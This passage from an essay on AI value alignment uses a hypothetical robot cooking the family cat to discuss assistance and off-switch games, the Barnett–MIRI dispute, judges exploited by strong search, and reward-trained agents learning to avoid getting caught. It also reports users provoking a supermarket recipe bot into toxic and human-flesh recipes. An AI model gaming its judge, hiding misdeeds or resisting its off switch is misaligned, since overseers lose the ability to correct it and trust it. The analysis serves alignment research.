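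Suppose the robot in the invented kitchen thinks that *w* is equally likely to be 0 or 100, that *p* is still 0.99, and that asking the family loses 1 point for the delay and bother. Cooking the stew without asking scores 10 − (0.99 × 50), or −39.5, and ordering a delivery without asking scores 7. If the robot asks, half the time it learns that nobody minds and cooks the stew, which scores 10, and half the time it learns that they mind very much and orders the delivery, which scores 7. The average is 8.5, or 7.5 after subtracting the point lost by asking. Asking is therefore the best choice, although nobody has programmed a rule about asking permission.

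An assistance game is the general form of this situation. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game for two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the human's reward. Only the human knows at the start what that reward depends on, so the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, without anyone having to add learning or teaching as separate goals. In their example, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, not come to want coffee itself. Likewise, a robot in an assistance game doesn't have to become fond of the family's cat, but it has to want what the family wants, and so take their fondness for the cat into account.

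Their results also suggest that watching may be a poor way to learn about pets. In one experiment, a simulated robot watched an expert take the best route across a grid and learned little except where the highest reward was. It learned much more about the rewards when the human chose a route to be informative. A robot watching a family that always cooks from a full fridge is in the same position as the robot watching the expert. It sees many dinners without cat, but it would see the same dinners if the family had no objection to eating cat and preferred chicken. The parent could teach it more by telling it in one sentence that pets are not food.

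The robot asks only when it is unsure enough. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to *w* being 100 rather than 0. With the other numbers unchanged, asking is best when *q* is between about 1% and 67%. If *q* is higher, the robot orders the delivery without asking. Russell compares a machine that has learned what its owner will say to Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's butler. If *q* is lower, the robot cooks the cat without asking. If *q* starts at exactly zero, no later evidence can raise it under the usual rule for updating probabilities. Russell admits to Carroll that making the robot's initial beliefs broad enough to include every possible set of human preferences is "a tall order". The designer no longer has to write down the correct weight for pets, but still has to avoid giving it zero probability.

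The usefulness of asking also depends on who answers. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. They prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly. A rational human blocks only bad plans, so the robot learns from the decision. If the robot can learn nothing from the human's response, its uncertainty makes no difference and it might as well use its average estimate, which in the kitchen is a weight of 50.

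People are not always rational, though. The same researchers give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The kitchen robot's choice is nearly as sensitive to human error. If the person who answers is wrong one time in a hundred, asking has almost no advantage, because a mistaken "yes" does so much harm. With two wrong answers in a hundred, the robot does better to order the delivery without asking. A hungry six-year-old probably gives wrong answers more often than that. Even so, the robot still needs to be uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is only imperfectly rational, a robot with no uncertainty will not keep leaving its off switch alone.

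A household robot may also have to serve several people with different preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) examine this problem in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* and warn that people may misrepresent what they want in order to influence the result. A child who wants pizza, for example, might pretend to be horrified by other dinners. Preferences also differ between families, and Russell does not want to install one set of values in every robot. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes him as calling "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid. Russell wants machines to predict each person's preferences separately and to treat the predictions as uncertain, so the same robot might cook rabbit for a family on a farm but ask the family next door before doing so.

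Researchers have so far tested most of this on toy problems. Russell told Carroll in 2020 that his group had tried such robots "in tiny little worlds". According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier studies typically used small grids, about ten or fewer possible settings for the human's reward, and goals such as collecting lemons. Its own test uses a Minecraft-like building environment with roughly 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. The theory is also still developing. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human's best action depends partly on what the robot already believes, since a helpful person teaches differently when the pupil knows more.

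Even with a complete theory, somebody would still have to make the robot's objective refer to what the family wants, and that objective could also be slightly wrong. For example, a robot rewarded for hearing "yes" would have a reason to ask its question while the parent was busy on the phone.

### How rare a weight of zero might be

The example treats *w* as a setting that somebody chooses separately from everything the robot knows. This fits the programmer in *Superintelligence*, who writes a utility function and leaves the machine to learn the rest, but it poorly describes a machine that gets all its abilities from training. Training adjusts one large collection of numbers inside a neural network, and those numbers produce both the machine's predictions and its choices. Nobody writes *w* down, so an observer who wants to know its value has to work it out from what the machine does.

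The most serious reply to Bostrom and Bensinger is that *w* = 0 is possible, but training might rarely produce it. Suppose a robot learns to cook from the reactions of the people who eat its dinners. If it gave no weight to their horror, it would serve pork to an observant Muslim guest whenever pork was quickest, and it would put the guinea pig's lettuce in the salad. Each complaint would push the training towards giving that horror more weight. By the time anyone called the robot a good cook, a weight of exactly zero might be very rare.

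Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes a related argument about much larger dangers. He agrees that a machine could have a drastically wrong objective if people had to hand-code its goals as a simple formula. But he sees no reason to assume that a superintelligent machine would understand morality or instructions so poorly that people would have to do this. In a story of Russell's, a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose single aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would consider infecting all living humans with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

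His test shows that the model recognises a terrible plan when someone describes one and asks about it. In terms of the kitchen example, this is evidence of a high *p*. It is weaker evidence about *w*, because the model had nothing to gain by choosing the plan, and trained models sometimes break norms they can state.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the reply further by rejecting the orthogonality thesis as an absolute separation of intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". This is plausible for animals, but it doesn't make their values considerate. A cat's evolved intelligence is full of values, and the cat would still eat the family's goldfish. A robot's learning likewise depends on what its training rewards,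 which may not include anything about pets.

The reply about training is stronger than the one about evolution, but it mostly concerns whether *w* is zero, and the table shows that a small positive weight can fail too. On an ordinary evening the fridge is full, and some harmless dinner scores perhaps 9.5. A robot with a weight of 2 and a *p* of 0.99 gives cat stew 8.02, so it cooks the harmless dinner and gets no complaint. This can continue for years, until an evening when the best harmless option scores only 7 and the robot cooks the stew. A good record therefore shows only that *w* has been large enough for the evenings that have occurred, and training on those evenings does nothing to increase it.

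Thorstad concedes that some errors of this kind will happen. He cites an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a setting with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations. He also points out that no known case comes close to what a catastrophe for humanity would require, though far less would have to go wrong for a system to cook a pet cat.

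## The view that learned understanding can be used as the objective

In Bostrom's and Bensinger's accounts, programmers have to write down an objective before the machine understands people, and the objective is fixed by the time it does. Language models, however, could discuss pets, dinners and upset children before anyone had built a superintelligent machine, so a designer can now consult one while still deciding what a robot's objective should be.

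In October 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett set out what he thought followed from this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023). It addresses Bensinger and two of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. MIRI is a nonprofit that has warned about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone else. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected advanced machines to misunderstand people, and says that it expected a different problem to be hard. His claim is narrower than the one many people had already made to MIRI's researchers, that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, refuted them because it understood human values.

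### A function that people can question

The argument starts from the complexity of human values. In a parable that Yudkowsky published in 2007, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a wish-granting device to move her away from the building's centre. The device moves her but does not keep her alive, which he forgot to request. Asking for her to be alive would not have been enough, since he also wants her unhurt. Anyone who writes an objective for a machine faces the same kind of list of requirements. MIRI called this the value identification problem, meaning the problem of separating valuable outcomes from the rest for a machine.

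Barnett then cites evidence that MIRI expected this to be difficult. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, he discussed the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. He also distinguished arriving at a good objective from making the system pursue it, and Barnett thinks Soares was worried about both.

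Barnett thought GPT-4 had made the first of these jobs much easier. People could describe an outcome to it in English, ask whether the outcome was good, and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. It also generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. He expected that people would soon be able to ask such questions of a model that also accepted images, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". Russell uses the same phrase for what his robot has failed to learn.

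Barnett concludes from this that MIRI should be somewhat more hopeful than before. He does not say that GPT-4 cares about human values, and in the comments on his post he says the hard part of the problem is getting a machine to adopt the right objective.

Russell's kitchen robot doesn't account for sentimental value. To fix this, the designer used to need a rule that covered cats, goldfish, the school hamster and a lamb that the children have named. If Barnett is right, the designer can instead describe each proposed dinner to a language model and ask how the family would feel about it.

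### Having the knowledge, getting it out and being driven by it

Three separate problems tend to get mixed up here, and a robot could get past one of them and fail at the next.

The first question is whether the system has the knowledge at all. Its network has to distinguish the pet on the sofa from the chicken in the fridge, and connect that difference with how the family would react. A system could have this knowledge without anyone outside being able to detect it.

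Extraction is the problem of getting the knowledge out reliably. Barnett emphasizes it most, because he thinks people overlook the difference between a machine that understands human values and a function that reports them. A machine that merely understands might lie when someone asks about the cat, or say nothing. Extraction can also fail without any dishonesty. Suppose the robot's planning software describes the dish as "a stew of lean meat already in the house". A judge that knows families do not eat their cats may still approve this, because the description omits where the meat came from. A reliable judge has to give the right answer for the descriptions and camera images that the robot would really send, as well as for the plain question "may I cook the cat?"

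The remaining problem is whether the knowledge drives what the system does. Even if the judge is faultless, its effect depends on how a designer connects its score to the robot's choices. The score could act as a veto, or the robot could weigh it against speed and nutrition, which brings back the small positive weight *w* that failed on the evening of the empty fridge. The robot might also consult the judge about recipes but never about catching animals.

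Developers already build something close to Barnett's function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they take a trained language model, add an output that produces a single score, and train it on pairs of answers to predict which one a person will prefer. They then train a second model to produce answers that score well. Because the scoring model is built from a language model, it starts with what that model has learned about people.

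Some participants in the discussion doubted that knowledge and motivation are so clearly separate in a language model. One pointed out that GPT-4 is useful because, for a system that produces text, predicting a good answer is nearly the same as giving one. Another asked what evidence there was that the model only predicts human preferences and does not have them. These are fair points about a chatbot, whose job is to answer. A cooking robot also has to act, and it can be able to give an excellent answer about whether to cook the cat while using a different calculation to choose its actions.

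### What Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger replied

Yudkowsky replied that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said that MIRI had always been talking about getting something into a machine's preferences, which he considers a different task from getting it into the machine's predictions. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the finished device but don't give us a reason to expect that anyone will build it.

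On this view, the parable about the burning building still matters because it shows how much an AI system's preferences must contain. If people have only an unreliable method for instilling preferences, a complicated target makes the job harder and more dangerous than a simple one would.

Barnett objected that Yudkowsky was answering a claim he had not made. Barnett accepted another participant's summary of his view as reasonably accurate. According to that summary, the complexity of human values had seemed to make them a small target that nobody would hit by chance, but a very short instruction to call GPT and ask it what is good now points at roughly the right place.

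One of Barnett's critics answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and nobody thinks it solves the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Barnett's defenders called the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow, lacks context and may be much less intelligent than the machine calling, whereas developers could build a language model into the system with access to the same information.

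For the cat, though, phoning a stranger would work very well. Almost anybody would tell the robot to leave the cat alone and order a pizza. Asking a stranger is inadequate only when the machine's plans are too complicated for that person to understand, and a plan to cook the cat is easy to understand. Barnett's proposal therefore looks strong for Russell's robot, even if MIRI is right about the machines it worries about most.

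Bensinger conceded more than Yudkowsky about the timing. He wrote that neither of them had predicted language ability at the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, and that this had changed some of their views about AI. He did not think it should make anyone much more hopeful about alignment, because MIRI had never considered poor language skills a major reason alignment was hard. When Barnett explained the difference between a machine that understands and a function people can inspect, Bensinger said he now saw why the distinction mattered to Barnett, but that MIRI had not considered such a function an important part of the problem either. Barnett disputed this by citing an old page from MIRI's circle, apparently by Yudkowsky. According to the page, a function that took a physical description of the universe and returned "our true intended notion of value" would probably solve the whole problem.

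The quotation shows that MIRI once wanted a function of this general kind. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 is such a function, because the one described on the page would capture our true values in full, while GPT-4 gives roughly the answers an average person would.

Bensinger also expanded on his point that the world corrects bad reasoning more than bad values. In his view, a machine that has learned half of what it needs to reason well is under pressure to learn the rest, because the gaps cause failures everywhere, but a machine with half of human values is under no such pressure. A robot that has learned to spare cats might never learn to spare goldfish. A commenter called 1a3orn replied that this depends on the training, which people control. If they penalise mistakes about goldfish, training corrects those too, and the corrections become finer as the robot's cruder errors disappear.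 That seems right for any mistake that somebody notices during training.

### What happens when a stronger system searches against the judge

Soares's objection bears more directly on Barnett's proposal. He accepts that GPT-4 can answer ordinary moral questions, such as what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. The hard part of specifying values, he says, is finding concepts "that are robustly worth optimizing for", meaning ones that still pick out something good after a powerful system has searched for whatever satisfies them best. He doesn't think that ordinary people can do this directly either, so matching an ordinary person is not enough. (He also puts the whole business of choosing what to aim at below 20% of the alignment problem, with most of the rest in making a machine aim at anything in particular.)

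To illustrate the effect of search, suppose that one proposal in a thousand is a bad dinner that the judge mistakenly scores above every good one. A robot that considers five proposals, drawn at random, has about a 0.5% chance of finding such a dinner. A robot that considers 5,000 has about a 99.3% chance, and it serves the bad dinner whenever it finds one because it chooses the highest score. The judge is equally accurate in both cases. On a test of ordinary dinners, it would score 99.9% of them correctly, and its owner would have no reason to suspect that the second robot almost always serves a bad one.

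Even a mediocre judge marks down an honestly described cat stew, so its mistakes would probably involve odd dishes that nobody thought to include in its training, or descriptions that leave out the part that matters. According to Soares, Yudkowsky had long discussed a machine that is unsure whether its objective is what people value or merely what they give a thumbs-up. It could find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't, as a robot would if it served the cat as chicken and received compliments.

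Another participant argued that greater understanding might not favour the intended objective over its rivals. As a machine learns more about the world, every objective that refers to something in the world becomes easier to specify. As the robot learns about the family, "dinners this family would accept" becomes simpler to represent, but so does "dinners this family will not complain about". Which objective training produces depends partly on which is simpler and partly on which fits the feedback, and on most evenings both fit. The gain Barnett describes is real, but it may also apply to objectives he would want to avoid.

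A judge does not have to be perfect. A manufacturer could restrict the robot to a few hundred familiar dinners, which would remove most of the strange proposals, and have it ask the parent about anything else. It could also give the judge direct access to the kitchen cameras, so that the judge does not have to rely only on the robot's description of the meat. These measures limit how hard the robot searches or how easily it can mislead the judge. They suit a household appliance better than a machine valued for finding plans that nobody has thought of.

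Soares's position is also closer to Barnett's than their exchange suggests. He thinks the right answer to the complexity of values is probably "indirection", having the machine refer to people's judgement instead of any written description of what is good. He expects small flaws in a language model's imitation of careful people to grow into large differences in the outcome, so he would rather the machine referred to the people themselves, much as Russell's robot refers to a person when it phones the parent.

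### Two meanings of "human values"

One commenter suggested that the two sides were using "human values" for different things. Barnett and most commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. MIRI meant what people would endorse after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and much more time to think, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can supply human values in the everyday sense, and so can a randomly chosen person. Supplying them in the ideal sense would require new moral ideas and long argument about cases nobody has yet imagined, which the commenter thought was as hard as original scientific research and far beyond GPT-4. He also wondered whether the ideal sense was coherent at all.

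Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky's full ambition required the ideal meaning, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had advised people to build machines for limited tasks first. Such a machine needs to know which ways of curing cancer would be unacceptable, and ordinary judgement provides much of that knowledge. Barnett also cited the essay *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky says that his pessimism is not about aligning superintelligences "on exact human values" or about moral dilemmas over which reasonable people disagree. If avoiding catastrophe does not require exact values, a judge of roughly human quality seems useful. Soares would answer that the judge must also stay reliable when a system searches for options it rates highly, which is a separate requirement from exactness.

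The family's cat is an easy case under either meaning. If asked today, the parents and children will say that nobody may cook it. After a thousand years of reflection, they might change many of their views, and perhaps decide that the taboo against eating cats is an accident of their culture, but their affection for this cat would still be a strong reason not to cook it. It is hard to think of a plausible line of reflection that would lead them to conclude that the robot was right to cook it.

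The two meanings agree about the cat, so a correct answer about it doesn't show which one a system has learned. The Sunday rabbit would be a better test, because the two meanings might disagree about it. A family that eats rabbit today might decide on reflection that the one in the pie had as strong a claim not to be eaten as the one in the garden, or it might not. A model whose answers match current opinion will rate the pie as acceptable. Whether a machine built to follow the family's considered values should cook it is an open question that no survey of current opinion can settle.

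For a domestic robot, the everyday meaning is nearly always the right one. A family that wants rabbit pie does not want its robot to overrule it based on a prediction about moral progress. The ideal meaning matters for machines that could determine the future in ways people cannot reverse, and success with pets provides almost no evidence about those machines.

### The dispute since 2023

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the old parable saying that it concerned the complexity of what a machine would have to want and had never been about what a superintelligence could predict. Barnett answered that a reliable, readable function for scoring outcomes would still avoid much of this complexity, because the machine would only have to care about maximising that function, which a designer could directly set as its objective.

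Yudkowsky objected to the word "directly" because a function has to exist somewhere as a physical thing. If it is a person pressing a button, a capable machine that investigates what controls its score will discover that it can also raise the score by drugging the person or seizing the button. Barnett was more optimistic about supervision. He argued that checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and that people can use other software, with no aims of its own, to help them check. He has a good case in a kitchen, where a parent who could never devise the menu can still check what is being cooked.

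The same exchange exposed a weakness in the argument from complexity. If an objective takes *N* binary digits to specify, pure luck would produce it about once in 2<sup>*N*</sup> attempts. One participant observed that this makes even a simple objective very unlikely. At 30 digits, the chance is about one in a billion. People therefore can't rely on luck to give a machine any particular objective, and the complexity of human values adds little to that conclusion. The outcome depends on how well people can steer the training, which the argument from complexity does not measure.

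A year later, Barnett stood by his main point but regretted the careless wording that had led so many people to misread it. He restated it in terms of behaviour. Language models, he argued, usually carry out instructions as the user intended, so the old fear of a machine that follows a flawed instruction to its logical extreme describes them poorly. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* similarly argued that language models already understand values as people put them into words, and that RLHF makes their answers fit those values fairly well, even on examples unlikely to have appeared in training. The commenter did complain that the models had become overzealous.

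Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, accepts much of this for the language models of that time but expects it to fail for their successors, because their abilities will come from a different source. When a language model learns from text that a person wrote a certain word next, it becomes more likely to produce that word itself. It therefore learns to behave like the people it observes, and picks up their considerate habits along with their skills. A learner that acts only for reward might watch a man queue for ice cream and find out how to get some, but this would not make it want to queue. Similarly, it could watch a thousand families feed their cats and learn that families do this, without coming to want to do it itself.

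Byrnes expects future machines to learn mostly from reward, more as he thinks brains do, and he thinks the literal-minded genie will then return as a serious problem. In an imagined conversation, he considers Barnett's remedy, which is to train a judge on examples of good and bad behaviour and use its score as the reward. He replies that RLHF works because it optimises only lightly, selecting among habits the model already has, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. When developers optimise hard against such a judge, the model produces nonsense that scores well, such as the word "bean" repeated many times. This is harmless in a chatbot, but a more capable learner would need that stronger optimisation to become competent at all, and he expects it to find effective plans that nobody wanted. He adds that a reward based on behaviour cannot distinguish "don't do bad things"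 from "don't get caught doing bad things".

His argument is a forecast about a type of machine that did not exist when he wrote, and he is more tentative about language models. He suspects that training them on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards success however the model achieves it, had already begun to erode their good habits. He cites heavy users' reports that the newer models lied and cheated more, which are suggestive but a poor substitute for measurement. Still, his argument gives a reason to ask how a particular robot learned to cook. A robot that copied people in ordinary kitchens may have picked up their habit of leaving the cat alone. If it instead learned by trial and error, for a reward based on clean plates, its treatment of the cat would depend much more on what the judge had noticed.

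## What a cooking task requires a machine to know

Several of the robots that can now cook something learned by copying people, but they mostly copied arm movements. Whether such a robot also learns anything about pets depends on how much of the job it does. Real machines share the work with people, whereas the argument about the competent cook assumes a robot that does everything from choosing the dinner to serving it. The simplest machines repeat a fixed movement. Others make one dish that a person has demonstrated, using ingredients supplied for them. A more capable machine could follow any recipe and substitute for missing ingredients. The hardest job is deciding what to make from whatever is in the house, as Russell's robot must when it finds the fridge empty.

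### Fixed movements and demonstrated dishes

A machine needs stored positions and timings, and perhaps a few sensors, to repeat a movement. China Daily's *Cooking robots recreate dishes of master chefs as AI perfects recipes* (2026) describes a machine in Changsha that makes chilli fried pork in just over two minutes, with AI controlling the heat, timing and seasoning. The machine has to monitor the cooking, but it doesn't need to represent pork as food or anything else as not food. It would presumably fry a different meat for the same length of time if someone loaded it.

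A robot that has to move around a kitchen can't rely on pure repetition. *Mobile ALOHA* (2024) describes a two-armed robot on wheels that learned seven household tasks from human demonstrations. Replaying a recorded demonstration never completed any of these tasks, even with every object back in its original place. The paper attributes this to the wheels, because a replayed half-turn ended more than 10 centimetres off on average. The robot therefore has to watch what it is doing and correct its errors.

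One of the seven tasks was to sauté a single shrimp. The robot pours oil into a hot pan, adds the raw shrimp, tilts the pan with one arm and flips the shrimp with a spatula held in the other. It then turns and tips the shrimp into a bowl. The robot trained on 20 demonstrations of 75 seconds each, or 25 minutes of cooking in all, and on 825 older recordings of similar arms doing unrelated jobs, such as sealing plastic bags and inserting a battery.

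In five trials, the robot always got the oil and the shrimp into the pan. It flipped the shrimp in three of them and served it in two, a success rate of 40%. Five trials are very few, and this result is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. Without the older recordings, the robot succeeded in one of five trials.

The policy behind this takes in camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, and returns target positions for the arms and speeds for the wheels. It has to locate the shrimp, the pan and the bowl, and it had trouble with the white bowl because it stood on a white table. It does not use the category of food. The robot learned to wipe up spilled wine and call a lift by the same method, and the 25 minutes of cooking never showed it an object to leave out of the pan.

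Newer robots can follow longer recipes. In *Vela* (2026), a wheeled robot makes an egg cake in four fixed stages, starting with a ladle of batter and finishing with the cake on a plate. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that makes a grilled cheese sandwich. It has to remember how long the sandwich has been in the pan, because it earns the point for cooking only if each side cooks for between 30 seconds and three minutes. In December 2026, Tau Robotics published a video of its humanoid robot making the company's founder a burger in one continuous take and then tidying up. The footage runs at four times normal speed (Edwards, 2026, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger*), and one successful attempt doesn't show how often the robot fails.

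These dishes take more skill than the shrimp, but people still chose each of them. The robot needs to represent how far along the dish is and what to do next. It doesn't need the norm against cooking pets, and lacking that norm doesn't make it a worse cook unless someone puts a pet on the counter.

Mobile ALOHA already refutes the strongest form of the objection to Russell's story, that no machine could have the skill without the understanding. A defender of the objection can fairly reply that a robot can barely cook if it succeeds with a single shrimp in only two of five attempts. But more demonstrations of the same dish would probably improve the flipping, and nothing about the method suggests that reaching a 99% success rate would require the robot to learn about pets.

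### Recipes and substitutes

A robot that follows recipes has to connect words with things so that it can find butter in a kitchen it has never seen. The robot Torne and colleagues describe can do part of this.

The researchers trained the machine on 42 recipes and tested it on five of them in unfamiliar kitchens. Its task was to fetch everything the cook would need, which can take up to fifteen minutes. The instructions for fried rice are to get the rice and tinned meat from a particular cabinet, the soy sauce from the fridge and the spatula from a particular drawer. Whoever wrote them had already decided what counted as food and where to find it, and could have written an instruction to get the cat from the sofa in the same form.

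*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible robot policy, which the company Physical Intelligence built on a vision-language model. It can peel vegetables and work an espresso machine without extra training for those tasks. When a person talked it through the steps, it also loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer. Developers can then use the recorded coaching to train a second policy that issues the steps itself. The training rewards the model for reproducing recorded actions, so the model may well absorb human habits. But no cat appears in a recording of somebody peeling carrots, so the recording shows the habit of leaving cats alone only by omission.

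Some systems let the person choose the dish but fix the ingredients beforehand. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot helps a person prepare any meal that the available ingredients allow. The person might ask for "something sweet and healthy", and the robot works out what they are making. Its actions, which include gathering, mixing, blending and cooking an item, are written in a formal planning language. If a programmer added the cat to the list of items, "cook the cat" would be a well-formed action.

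Substitution is harder because the robot has to propose an ingredient that the recipe does not name. A program that ranks candidates by protein, fat and texture might rate cat as a good replacement for rabbit. A program that learns from recipes which ingredients appear in similar dishes would hardly ever suggest cat, because hardly any recipe contains it. But it would also rarely suggest an edible plant that its recipes happened to omit. It cannot tell an untried ingredient from a forbidden one, which matters once something puts cat on the list of candidates.

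### Deciding what to make

Household robots in 2026 have barely begun to decide for themselves what to serve. The SeeLight S1, a wheeled humanoid from the Chinese company GigaAI, comes fairly close, and a first batch of 100 is now in household testing. According to Global Times' *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, it responded to a request for breakfast by fetching bread, heating fried chicken in a microwave and serving the meal in under eight minutes. The head of the SeeLight brand says the robot plans the steps itself. But it made the breakfast in a model apartment after up to a month of training on site, so it may have learned the menu in training rather than chosen it.

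Other robots do chores in unfamiliar homes but do not cook there. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that a humanoid made by Figure, a Californian company, tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 houses it had never seen. Figure says the robot completed 56% of whole tasks. None of these trials tested what a robot would do if it had to cook in a home with a cat and an empty fridge.

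Software that only writes recipes faced this problem earlier. In June 2023, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot to help customers use up leftovers. It asked them what they had at home and generated a recipe. Business Insider's *A supermarket experimented with AI to generate meal ideas for leftovers* (2023) reports that the bot ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, and needed at least three ingredients.

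Customers soon typed in other things from around the house. Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023) lists recipes for chloramine gas, "methanol bliss" and a sandwich containing ant poison. Irish Examiner's *Supermarket AI meal planner app suggests recipe* adds "bleach-infused rice surprise". Another recipe, for an "aromatic water mix", would have produced chlorine gas.

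The tool's design explains much of this. Its input was a list of ingredients, so the software treated whatever a customer typed as an ingredient and combined it with the rest. A model can fail in this way even if it would correctly answer a direct question about whether bleach is safe to drink, because it has to apply that knowledge while turning the list into a recipe, and no step in the process prompts it to do so.

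One recipe is a closer parallel to cooking a cat than the poisonous ones are. Next Nature's *AI supermarket bot suggests serving human flesh and chlorine gas* reports that when a user entered human flesh as an ingredient, the bot produced a "mysterious meat stew" containing 500 grams of it. Few people would say the stew's main problem is a health risk. Recipes using human flesh must be about as rare as recipes using cat, but the bot still wrote one when the ingredient was listed.

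These users were clearly trying to provoke the bot, and the company complained that a small minority had used it inappropriately. The company later limited what users could do with the tool. PAK’nSAVE’s *Savey Meal-bot* (2023) reports that the bot had produced about 88,300 unique recipes by the time it was retired in March 2025, and the screenshots do not show what share of them were dangerous. Most customers presumably entered leftovers and got something edible. They had already sorted food from non-food before typing, and when a few customers entered non-food items, the software did not filter them out.

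### Edible and acceptable

A machine could learn from chemistry to keep bleach out of rice, but not to keep a pet cat out of a stew, because cat meat is nutritious. People exclude the cat because of how they regard it, and not everyone regards animals the same way.

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tested something close to Russell's example. They interviewed 180 adults and 180 children aged 10 to 12 in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Recife, in the poor north-east, and Porto Alegre, in the wealthier south. In one story, a car kills a family's dog. The family has heard that dog meat is delicious, so they cook the body and eat it for dinner.

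The interviewers asked whether anyone should stop or punish the family. They also described one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and asked whether either custom was bad. The table gives the adults' answers, with 30 people in each group.

| Adults interviewed | Would stop or punish the family | Consider it wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower status | 57% | 60% |
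| Recife, higher status | 40% | 13% |
| Porto Alegre, lower status | 50% | 60% |
| Porto Alegre, higher status | 33% | 17% |
| Philadelphia, lower status | 80% | 57% |
| Philadelphia, higher status | 10% | 7% |

The largest difference in answers about punishment is between two groups in Philadelphia who lived close to each other. A robot that knew only which city it was in would predict these answers badly. The groups are small, and they differ in more than income. The higher-status adults were university students. In Philadelphia they were all white and the lower-status adults were all Black, so the figures don't show how much of the difference is due to class, education or race.

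About a third of the adults thought the dinner might harm someone, and most of those were thinking of the family's own health. Yet 72% said seeing it would bother them. A machine that tried to infer the norm from possible harm would therefore miss much of what people object to. Haidt and colleagues found that, among the groups that moralised most, feelings about an act predicted moral judgements better than beliefs about harm did.

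The story is also milder than Russell's. The dog is already dead and the family chooses to eat it, whereas the robot kills a living pet and decides for everyone. A student who thinks eating the dog is the family's own business could still be furious with the robot.

The norm can change within one country, as is happening in South Korea. In January 2024, its parliament banned breeding, slaughtering, distributing and selling dogs for food, with full enforcement from February 2027. *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban* (Ko, 2026) reports that 198 of 1,537 registered dog farms were still operating on 21 September 2026. *South Korea's dog meat restaurants face their final 'dog days'* (Teo, 2026) connects the old custom with traditional medicine and poverty, and the change in attitudes with people keeping dogs as companions.

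In a survey of 2,000 people shortly before South Korea passed its law against dog meat, more than 90% said they did not intend to eat it. The Straits Times' *In South Korea, some savour last season of legal dog meat* reports that the remaining customers at one market near Seoul are mostly elderly, and that many restaurants there have switched to black goat stew. Lee Kang-chun, who has spent 37 years in the trade, thinks it right to end the practice but still serves dog stew to his regulars. The law changed the rule about what he and his neighbours should cook without changing their skill at cooking.

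However, nobody in these reports is eating a pet. The rule that a family's own pets are not food probably varies much less than the rule that dogs are not food. To apply the rule about pets, a robot has to know whose animal it is as well as its species.

### How good a cook has to be before it needs the norm

Only one of the four jobs, choosing the dinner, gives much support to the argument about the competent cook. Even for that job, a crude rule such as cooking only things with a supermarket barcode might be enough in a city flat.

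Ordinary testing might not show that such a robot lacked the norm. If a robot has some reason to consider cooking a pet on one evening in a thousand, ten one-evening trials have about a 1% chance of including such an evening, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000 trials. The cooking experiments described above used five or ten trials per task, with the ingredients already chosen.

The argument is much stronger for a robot that chooses dinners in thousands of homes and is nearly always right about what each family will eat. Some of these families keep hens or rabbits, and some follow religious rules about meat. Predicting what people will accept is part of the job, so a robot that did it well would have value understanding almost by definition. It might still cook the cat if its objective gave the family's feelings too little weight. Its makers probably wouldn't rely on cooking to teach it these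 things, since they could start with a language model already trained on text about pets.

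## How much language models know about everyday norms

Building a household robot on a language model helps only if the model has learned what people find acceptable, including things people rarely write down. In most available tests, a model must state or predict a judgement. The results are therefore evidence about value understanding, and a robot or software agent built on the same model may still act differently.

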